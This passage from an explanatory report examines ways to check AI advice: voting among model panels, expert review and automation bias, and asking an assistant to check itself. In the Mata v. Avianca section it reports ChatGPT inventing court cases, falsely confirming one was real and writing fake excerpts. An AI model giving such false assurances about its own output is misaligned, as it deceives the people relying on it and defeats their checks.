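Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time, with *ρ* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.6. Then *k* is 1, and the brackets are 0.2/1, 1.2/2 and 2.2/3. The first model is wrong 20% of the time. When it is wrong, the second is also wrong 60% of the time, and when both are wrong, the third is also wrong 73% of the time. All three are therefore wrong on 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.733 = 8.8% of questions. Multiplying by 0.6³ gives a floor of 1.9% for how often all three give the same wrong answer. With independent errors, all three would be wrong on 0.8% of questions and would give the same wrong answer on 0.17%, so correlation makes this undetectable error eleven times as common.

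The same assumptions determine how 1,000 questions would divide up:

| Result | Correlated errors (*ρ* = 0.5) | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three models are right | 672 | 512 |
| Two are right and one is wrong | 144 | 384 |
| Two give the same wrong answer and the third differs | 73 | 38 |
| All three answers differ | 92 | 64 |
| All three give the same wrong answer | 19 | 2 |

With correlated errors, a majority vote gets 816 questions right, hardly more than the 800 one model gets right alone. Suppose the reviewer instead accepts only unanimous answers and looks up the rest. Of the 691 accepted answers, 19 are wrong, so the residual error is about 2.8% instead of 20%. As a check on the first model's advice, this method has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 16%. A panel that barely improves the answers can therefore still be quite good at showing which ones need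 a closer look.

A team needs to measure *a*, *ρ* and *s* for its own work, which requires questions with known answers. Liu thinks a few hundred are enough. The formula can be badly wrong when several wrong answers are popular. On MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions from many subjects, it predicted a floor of 41%, but the measured value was 14.3%. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, it predicted 0.5%, but the measured value was 4.0%. Liu got much closer predictions, 15.5% and 2.2%, by measuring how wrong answers were spread over several popular mistakes.

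### How often unanimous answers are right

Liu's main panel consisted of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. In one test, the Qwen model wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and Liu compared several methods of picking a correct one from the same twelve. The methods differed most clearly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Self-consistency picked a correct solution for 11 problems (36.7%). Picking the solution that the panel agreed with worked for 17 (56.7%), and none of the twelve solutions was correct for the other 13.

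When the Qwen model instead scored its own solutions from 0 to 10, picking the highest-scoring one worked for only 30%. This method did worse than picking the model's most common answer on five of the seven benchmarks.

The test had only 30 problems, but the panel had the same 20-point lead when DeepSeek's model wrote the solutions. Taking more samples from one model did not close the gap either. Self-consistency with 32 answers per problem from the Qwen model reached 43.3%, while a vote among four models that each answered once reached 70%.

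For a reviewer, it matters more how often the panel is right when all four models agree. Liu's figures vary widely between subjects:

| Benchmark | Questions on which all four agree | Correct when all four agree | Shared-error floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
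| AIME 2025 | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The panel agreed on only 26 of the 198 GPQA questions, and it was wrong on six of those 26. The 3.0% floor is those six as a share of all 198 questions, but a reviewer who trusted the unanimous answers would have been misled by almost a quarter of them.

The figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are probably too pessimistic, though. Liu's panel scored only 45.8% on MMLU-Pro, whereas Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone on a sample from the same benchmark. A gap that large suggests that Liu's program asked the questions or marked the answers incorrectly, and marking correct answers as wrong inflates the floor. Liu inspected the six shared errors on GPQA and found that two were correct answers in a form the program had not recognised.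 In another, all four models gave an energy per mole where the official answer gave the same energy per gram. That difference is minor in an exam, but confusing units can cause serious damage in engineering work.

Answer keys contain mistakes as well. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models on MMLU-Pro and found seven questions on which at least 36 of them chose the same option, which the answer key marked as wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. If every model's answer contradicts a page of documentation, the page is also worth rechecking, although its date may explain the conflict.

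Agreement between models also helped predict whether code would pass tests. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the four models' programs behaved identically on 147, and 95.2% of those passed a separate set of tests. On the 17 tasks where behaviour differed, only 52.9% passed. These results are probably weak evidence about security settings, since ordinary tests tend to miss unsafe ones.

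### Weak models can outvote a strong one

In Liu's tests, the panel often did better than one model asked repeatedly, but a reviewer may already have access to a better model than the average panel member. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without web access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was correct on only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

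Chen found the same problem with smaller panels, testing all 455 possible groups of three from a set of 15 models. On average, a vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the best model in the group on MMLU-Pro, and 2 points less accurate on a mixture of easier benchmarks. Two weaker models that share a mistake can outvote a stronger one that is right, and this seems to happen more often than two weaker models correctly outvoting a stronger one that is wrong.

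Despite these results, voting can still help someone who has no idea which model is best. The Colombian vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was only about 75%. Liu concedes that a vote doesn't beat the best model when the models are very unequal, but argues that people rarely know in advance which model is best. That is fair for unusual questions, but a reviewer with one leading model and three small free ones has a good idea which is best, and shouldn't let the small ones overrule it.

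Voting did better when Chen chose models of similar accuracy. Three different models then beat three answers from the best single model by a modest 2.7 percentage points on average. On MATH-500, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results for this approach in *Consensus is Not Verification*. They asked five freely downloadable models yes/no or true/false questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. Each model answered every question 25 times, giving up to 125 votes per question. They tried simple majorities and several more complex rules, such as giving more weight to confident answers. No rule consistently did better than a single answer from a single model.

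On factual questions, for example, taking a vote among 25 answers from the same model raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% and changed three others' by no more than a tenth of a point. There were only 100 questions, so even the larger change could be luck. On questions about future events, every method did about as well as a coin toss. On 35 questions from a very difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, the models did far worse than chance. This is partly because the exam's makers kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong, but the result still shows how a hundred votes can make a wrong answer look certain.

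The researchers also tested whether models agree only because they share knowledge. They showed the models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D for each one. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No choice was correct, so some of the agreement between models must come from similar habits of choosing.

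Yes/no questions, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard as the most favourable case for voting, are in one respect the least favourable, because two models that are both wrong have to give the same answer. This makes *s* equal to 1 in Liu's formula and raises the floor in the worked example from 1.9% to 8.8%. An AIME problem is close to the opposite case, since models that get it wrong can scatter over a thousand possible numbers, while those that get it right all give the same one.

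This probably explains much of the conflict between the two studies. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest that voting also succeeds in mathematics because a separate program can check the answers and filter out the wrong ones. But Liu's panel did well on AIME without using such a program to choose its answers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' data also fit the first explanation. When a model's most common answer to a problem was wrong, that answer made up 20% to 63% of its wrong responses on AIME and 65% to 87% on the easier MATH problems, where voting has less to add anyway.

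Models answer some technical questions by calculation and others mostly by recall. If they miscalculate the answer to "How many bytes does this structure occupy?", they will often do so in different ways. The answer to "What is the minimum iteration count?" is also a number, but models mostly recall it, so they may all give the same outdated figure. How far to trust their agreement therefore depends on the question's subject and whether it takes calculation or recall, as well as on the number of possible answers.

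Models can agree on a wrong answer, and choosing more accurate models doesn't necessarily prevent this. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models and found that in one dataset, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical mistakes. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Two products may also run on the same underlying model, so a reviewer should find out which model each assistant uses before treating their answers as independent.

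### Questions that every model gets wrong

If no model in a panel gives the right answer, neither voting nor any other method of choosing among their answers can produce it. Chen used this fact to show that the accuracy of any such method can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that all the models get wrong. β is at least as high as the shared-error floor because it also includes questions on which the models make different mistakes. In the worked example, β is 8.8% and the floor is 1.9%.

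Chen collected answers from 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them failed 17 of the 330 problems taken from MATH-500, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have been more than 94.8% accurate. Models released since then may solve some of the 17.

Checking models in pairs won't reveal the all-wrong rate. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions:

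- In the first case, question 1 defeats A and B, question 2 defeats A and C, question 3 defeats B and C, and all three models get question 4 right.
- In the second case, question 1 defeats only A, question 2 only B and question 3 only C, but question 4 defeats all three.

In both cases, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair fails together on exactly one, so the error correlations are identical. Yet the all-wrong rate is zero in the first case and 25% in the second. Chen's objection also applies to Liu's formula, which uses the average correlation between pairs and fills in the rest with an assumption about difficulty. The resulting error may be small for a panel of three or four models. When Chen used a standard statistical model to predict β from pairwise correlations, the prediction was right for two models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67.

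The form of the question mattered here too. On multiple-choice GPQA, each question was answered correctly by at least one of Chen's models. He then removed the options from 79 of the questions and asked the models to write their own answers, which a panel of five AI judges marked. All the models failed on the same 10 questions (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually pick the right letter, if only by luck. People who ask for technical advice rarely supply four options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model in a panel is wrong.

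### Choosing an answer or flagging doubt

The studies disagree less about panels than their titles suggest, because they measure two different uses. One use is voting to choose an answer, where a panel of models of unequal ability often does worse than its best member. A reviewer can instead use the panel as an alarm, as the railway used its second program.

Even the Colombian results look better if a reviewer accepts only unanimous answers. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions, and all 15 were wrong on only five. The reviewer would therefore have accepted between 95 and 100 answers, at least 95% of them correct, and would have had to look up the remaining 200 or more. Some of the five failures were hard to attribute to the models, since one question referred to a document that they never received and another was ambiguous.

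Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest treating agreement as a warning sign, because models are better at predicting what other models will say than at judging what is true. This seems too strong as a general rule, because in all seven of Liu's benchmarks, answers were more likely to be correct when the models agreed than when they didn't. But the warning is sound for questions where a common mistake is likely, and a reviewer who knows the subject's common mistakes can often recognise these questions.

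Each extra model makes a unanimous error less likely, but it also makes it more likely that at least one model will disagree with a correct answer. In the worked example, a fourth model with the same properties would cut the floor from 1.9% to 0.9%, while the share of questions on which all the models are right would fall from 67% to 64%. Three or four models of similar strength from different companies are probably enough for most purposes, and checking the documentation would be a better use of time than asking a tenth.

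### Agreement about the password advice

The team with the password-storage answer could put each part of it to three more assistants. What it would learn depends on the claim.

Other assistants would probably name an established package if asked which Python library implements Argon2id, and the mismatch would expose `argonvault` as an invention. But if another model did name `argonvault`, that wouldn't prove the package exists, since models can invent the same name. Asking several models therefore adds little to checking the package registry.

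Agreement is most dangerous on the iteration count. The old figure of 10,000 must appear in many tutorials, so several models could easily have learned it. Three assistants that all answer "10,000" may provide no more evidence than one outdated source. Web search doesn't guarantee independence either, because all three may open the same old page. If one answers "600,000", the team should ask each assistant for its source and compare the dates rather than go with the majority.

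Models that answer from memory may all give the old section number, 5.1.1. Opening the current document would be faster than comparing the models' answers, and the team would know the number for certain.

If every assistant recommends the vendor Corvane, its service may be good, or it may just be the one that people write about most. The team can't tell which from the agreement alone. If the assistants recommend different vendors, the team at least learns that it has a choice to make.

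To find a missing warning, the team can ask each model what could go wrong if the team keeps the old bcrypt hashes, then list every problem that any model mentions. It shouldn't take a vote, because if only one of four models mentions the length limit, a majority vote would discard the most useful warning. The list will contain some false alarms, but each item gives the reviewer something specific to look up.

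Asking several assistants probably wouldn't catch the federal requirement. They would all receive the same question, which doesn't mention a federal agency, so they would probably all recommend Argon2id.

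## Validation by a domain expert

An engineer who has built login systems for federal agencies would probably ask about FIPS 140 as soon as they started reading the assistant's answer. That question would expose a fault that source checks and panels of models usually miss. But experts also make mistakes when they review a machine's advice. Most of the good measurements of those mistakes come from studies of doctors and teachers, and far fewer come from studies of engineers.

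### What an expert can catch

An expert can often reject a number without looking it up, because it is far outside the usual range. Suppose an assistant recommends a 1.5 mm² cable for a 7-kilowatt water heater on a 230-volt supply. The heater draws about 30 amperes, and European electricians mostly use 1.5 mm² cable for lighting, so an electrician would see the problem at once. The same applies to the iteration count in the password example. If 600,000 iterations take a quarter of a second on the team's server, 10,000 take about four milliseconds, and a security engineer who expects password hashing to be slow would wonder why it finished so quickly.

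Someone who has done the job before can notice missing steps more easily. The assistant said that old bcrypt hashes could stay in the database until each user next logs in. An engineer who has done such a migration would ask about users who never log in again, since their old hashes would stay indefinitely. The same engineer might also remember bcrypt's length limit from an old bug report.

Experts also have information about the case that the AI was never given. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual information and gives an example from chest X-rays. A cloudy patch on the image may be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus if the patient has had pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no persistent cough. A program given only the X-ray can't make that distinction. Radiologists' diagnoses improved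 when the researchers gave them the patients' clinical histories. The password team's contract with a federal agency is also contextual information.

Sometimes the team has asked the wrong question. For example, it might ask an AI assistant how to store passwords when the agency already runs a central login service, so the new system may not need to store them at all. The assistant will usually just explain how to store them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes failing to question the premise of a request as a well-known weakness of language models.

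Even when an expert reviews a recommendation, somebody still has to look up the exact details. Few security engineers could say from memory which section of SP 800-63B-4 covers browser cookies, and one who has never heard of `argonvault` may assume that it is new.

### Experts who follow a wrong suggestion

People who see a suggested answer before forming an opinion tend to stay close to that answer, which psychologists call anchoring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. To establish the system's credibility, the first ten suggestions were correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

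| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The three experience groups performed almost the same when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that chose its reviewers by watching them work with correct suggestions could not have told which of them would handle incorrect ones well.

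The same thing happens with real patients. In a study of automated electrocardiogram readings cited in *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

#### A trial with trained physicians

Training is an obvious remedy. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan whose 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases) and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual medical resources. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other 22, the researchers had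 planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant was in scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. The protocol and analysis plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), is dated about three weeks before the trial began, which makes it less likely that the researchers picked an analysis to suit their results.

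These averages understate the harm in cases with a planted error, because half of the advice given to the flawed-advice group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered vignettes, the flawed-advice group's first choice was correct in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error. Even that figure may overstate the physicians' ability to spot errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the correct diagnoses presumably came from participants who never saw the flawed advice.

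Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so it doesn't show that doctors do worse with AI than without it. There was also no untrained group, so the trial can't show that the training was useless. Half of the advice in one group was wrong, which is probably a much higher error rate than a doctor would meet in ordinary use. The same physicians might do better or worse if errors were rarer.

Physicians in the other group, who received error-free advice, still made the wrong first choice in 9.5% of cases, so some of them must have overlooked or rejected good advice.

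### Does the AI label make a difference?

Doctors might have accepted the same errors from a human colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people respond differently to wrong advice when they think it comes from an AI. They gave 1,339 teachers across Greece a student's exercise with five answers, each marked correct or incorrect, and the same wrong suggested score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and others that an AI system had.

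The score was always wrong by three points. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct and the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, one answer was correct and the fair score was 2. Each teacher then entered a score, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair score.

| Suggested score of 5 | Average distance from the fair score, human label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted effect of the AI label (95% confidence interval) |
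|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair score 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair score 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' age, subject, county and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but this does not rule out an effect, because the interval is wide and includes an increase as large as the one for harsh scores. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

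Teachers left much of the error uncorrected under both labels. The fair score was easy to work out from the marked answers, yet teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh score still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average. Some of that gap may be honest disagreement about what the work deserved, which can't be ruled out because no group graded the exercise without a suggested score. The AI label added only 0.3 points to the gap.

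Goulas and colleagues suggest that harsh scores got through more easily because teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. They estimate that the grader's perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because teachers rated the grader after choosing a score, and on average they rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions.

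If engineers react in the same way, a reviewer might challenge AI advice that a thin cable is sufficient, but accept advice to use one twice as thick as necessary. This is a guess, since nobody in this experiment was reviewing technical advice. The results by subject give some reason to doubt it, because the AI label had a clear effect on humanities teachers but no detectable effect on teachers of science, technology and mathematics. The label also had a clear effect on teachers who were younger, held higher degrees or felt confident with technology, whom an organisation might well choose to review AI output. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences between groups are uncertain.

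### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (August 2026 revision), 227 professional radiologists trusted an AI program too little, unlike the experts discussed so far, who trusted machines too much. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with the clinical history, the program's predictions or both, and sometimes with neither. The program was an image classifier that gave the probability of each condition. The researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

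The program's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but access to the program's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their estimates moved towards them. Diagnoses got better when the program's predictions were very certain and worse when they were uncertain.

Someone who combines evidence correctly should never do worse, on average, with more of it. Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a formula based on odds, where a probability of 75% is the same as odds of 3 to 1. Simplified, it is

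log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own information).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. For someone who combines the evidence correctly, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and the strength includes only what the prediction adds to what that person already knows. A radiologist gives the AI too much weight relative to their own information if *b* is larger than *d*, and too little if *b* is smaller.

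Two simultaneous mistakes best explained the data. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own information, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A reviewer makes the second mistake by counting three assistants that learned from the same tutorial as three separate pieces of evidence.

A made-up case shows how the two mistakes interact. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. The AI's prediction has a strength of 3 on its own, but it is based entirely on the same shadow, so it adds no new evidence.

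| How the radiologist combines the evidence | Final odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Counts the shadow once (correct) | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Counts it twice, with full weight on the AI (*b* = 1) | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Counts it twice, with half weight on the AI (*b* = 0.5) | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |

Here, underweighting the AI offsets some of the damage from double counting, which is treating overlapping evidence as independent. A training course that only taught radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their estimates worse. Double counting can make AI assistance harmful, but Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone never would, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

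They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. That conclusion depends on what the radiologist and the AI can each do. The program saw only images. A chat assistant that can also read the clinical history would leave the radiologist with less to add in the way of information that the AI lacks.

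The mammogram readers deferred to the AI while these radiologists underweighted it, but the two studies had different set-ups. Dratsch and colleagues' readers saw a single suggested rating from a system that had just been right ten times in a row, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw probabilities, which are easier to discount partially. The same expert could also show both effects, giving the AI too little weight overall and still being swayed by it when it is wrong.

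### Outside the specialty, and without an answer of one's own

Experts often have authority over subjects they don't know well. A database engineer may be the most senior person available to check the password advice, and may understand all of it, without ever having chosen an iteration count. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than other clinicians do. It also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made people less accurate than they were without AI.

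Programmers have trouble judging even small pieces of AI output in their own field. In a controlled experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers evaluate assertions, which are lines of code that stop a program if a stated condition is false. The programmers judged the assertions poorly and were overconfident in their judgments. This weakens the case for some researchers' proposal that developers review AI-written assertions instead of the full program, because there is much less to read.

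An assertion can be true and still mislead. Suppose an assistant writes one requiring every stored password hash to be non-empty. It will always pass, whatever the iteration count. A programmer who does not independently know what the code should guarantee can confirm that the line is valid and learn almost nothing about whether the passwords are safe. Overconfidence makes this worse, since an unsure reviewer may at least ask a colleague.

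Telling programmers that code came from an AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used an eye tracker to follow 32 participants as they reviewed code labelled as AI-generated or unlabelled. As the title says, participants gave the labelled code more time but the same scrutiny. Eye movements can't show whether the extra time was useful. Still, a manager can't assume that longer reviews of AI code are more thorough.

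### Authors who had already answered the question

Experts did much better in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, where they had spent months on the same questions the AI was trying to answer. The researchers gave the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to AI agents, models that can carry out long tasks with software tools. One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated and controlled by changing the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate because new data differ from the old.

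The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Researchers who wrote the original studies then reviewed the papers as they would any conference submission. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personality paper a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

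Some of the experts' knowledge would have been hard for an ordinary reviewer to match. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the alarm paper, recognised that its proposed method was either identical to one earlier paper's or a fraction of another's. He also knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't work, so he could accept its negative results on them and still reject its sweeping conclusion that no such signal could work. Someone without that experience might have wondered whether the agent had run its experiments badly.

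David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, knew that his team wanted the question to produce a map of traits that people could use to design and search for new personalities. He noted that the agent's paper missed this purpose, though he added that he wouldn't include the remark in a real review. He also knew that the harmful behaviours the agent had tried and failed to produce are difficult to bring out, and he suspected that it failed largely because its training sets were small.

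But many of their objections needed no inside knowledge. The agent had picked the five personality traits by hand. It had trained models on text full of words typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting such words, which is close to circular. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

The agents' own AI reviewer had raised several of the same problems, including the leap from a few failed signals to a general claim, but it buried them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The human experts were better at saying which faults were fatal. When a team asks an expert to review AI advice, it may therefore be more useful to ask "What would make you reject this?" than "Do you have any comments?"

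Two rejected papers are weak evidence of a high detection rate, and the false alarm rate is unknown because the set contained no good papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches.

The bigger obstacle to repeating this success is that few teams can find a reviewer who has already solved their problem, and those that could would have little need for the assistant. A simpler substitute is to have the expert write down a rough answer before reading the AI's. It won't be as good as one based on months of research, but the expert can compare the two answers and see where they disagree.

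### When the model is better than the reviewer

Expert review looks most doubtful when the model is better at the subject than the expert. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 did not do significantly better. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources, though the confidence interval was wide (2 to 30 points). *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial of GPT-4 in which physicians improved modestly. Both trials used a model that is now old, so reviewers today probably encounter stronger models more often.

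A reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still be useful, depending on what happens after they disagree. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions and an expert on 80, and their errors are unrelated. Both are then right on 72 questions, only the model is right on 18, only the expert is right on 8, and neither is right on 2.

An expert who overrules the model whenever they disagree lowers the number of correct answers from 90 to 80. Never overruling it keeps all 90 but makes the review pointless. If the expert instead consults the documentation or runs a test at each disagreement, and this always settles the question correctly, 98 answers end up right. The expert has to look into at most 26 questions, and the model was right on 18 of them. A reviewer who remembers being wrong in most of these disagreements may stop raising them, including the 8 in which the model was wrong.

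In practice, the expert and the assistant make some of the same errors, so the gain would be smaller. It would shrink further if the expert had already asked the same assistant without saying so, because the two would then agree more often even when the assistant was wrong.

The comparison also changes from one claim to the next. In the password example, the assistant's training data may well have covered more about hashing than anyone on the team has read, and current guidance is a more reliable source for the iteration count than an engineer's memory. The engineer's time is better spent on information the assistant couldn't have had, such as what the contract requires and what will happen to inactive accounts.

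## Reviewers who use the tool they are checking

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a court decision it had given him was real, and ChatGPT said it was. The judge's ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), describes what happened before and after this exchange.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer at the law firm representing Mata, wanted decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. The firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine". He asked it to argue Mata's side and then to supply supporting cases. It made them up, including one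 called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked before submitting the case to the court, and that ChatGPT had misled him. He later declared that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth. Castel counted the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. Because the accounts conflict, they don't prove that ChatGPT's assurance led to any filing, but the assurance was false whenever he asked for it. Schwartz also asked to see the court's opinion, and ChatGPT's reply began with "Certainly!", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*. When the judge ordered the firm to produce the decisions, the firm submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

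Checks outside ChatGPT gave the opposite result. Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it, and Avianca's lawyers and the judge couldn't find most of the cited cases. ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese* leads to a different case, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic. Schwartz testified that he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access. This looks like the strong form of automation bias, because he had contrary evidence and explained it away. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, a colleague and their firm.

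Asking the chatbot is the most obvious way of using a tool to check itself. Reviewers can also do it without noticing:

| What the reviewer does | What is still independent of the assistant |
|---|---|
| Asks the assistant whether its answer is right | Nothing, unless the assistant runs a search or a test and the reviewer looks at the result |
| Reads the assistant's explanation | The reviewer's own knowledge, and any step that the reviewer can redo without the assistant |
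| Asks another product built on the same model | The documents and tools that the second product uses |
| Asks a colleague who used the same assistant | Whatever the colleague already knew or looked up elsewhere |

### Asking the assistant to check itself

Intrinsic self-correction is a model's attempt to correct its own answer without outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse afterwards. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reported that challenging a model's answers lowered its performance. A reviewer who keeps asking "Are you sure?" may therefore raise a false alarm that leads the assistant to abandon a correct answer, and still not find the errors.

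Those models are now old, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that several training methods have since improved self-correction. To study why models miss their own mistakes, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The simplest error was 1 + 1 = 3. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

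Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the error is in the model's text) / (success rate when it is in the user's text).

For example, a model that reaches the right answer after 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open-source models was 64.5%. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often fix these errors but didn't do so unprompted. Tsui attributes this to their training examples, which rarely show a writer catching a mistake halfway through.

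A reviewer's follow-up question differs somewhat from Tsui's test, in which the models continued writing after an error and nobody asked them to check anything. In another test, closer to what a reviewer might do, he took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A reviewer can easily paste an assistant's answer into a new conversation as "a colleague's suggestion", but these figures suggest that this would miss about nine out of ten such errors.

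Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a model's check improves the answers it accepts. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before the check, which equals the fall in the error rate. In the earlier example of 200 recommendations, where review reduced the error rate from 20% to 6.5%, the gain would be 13.5 percentage points.

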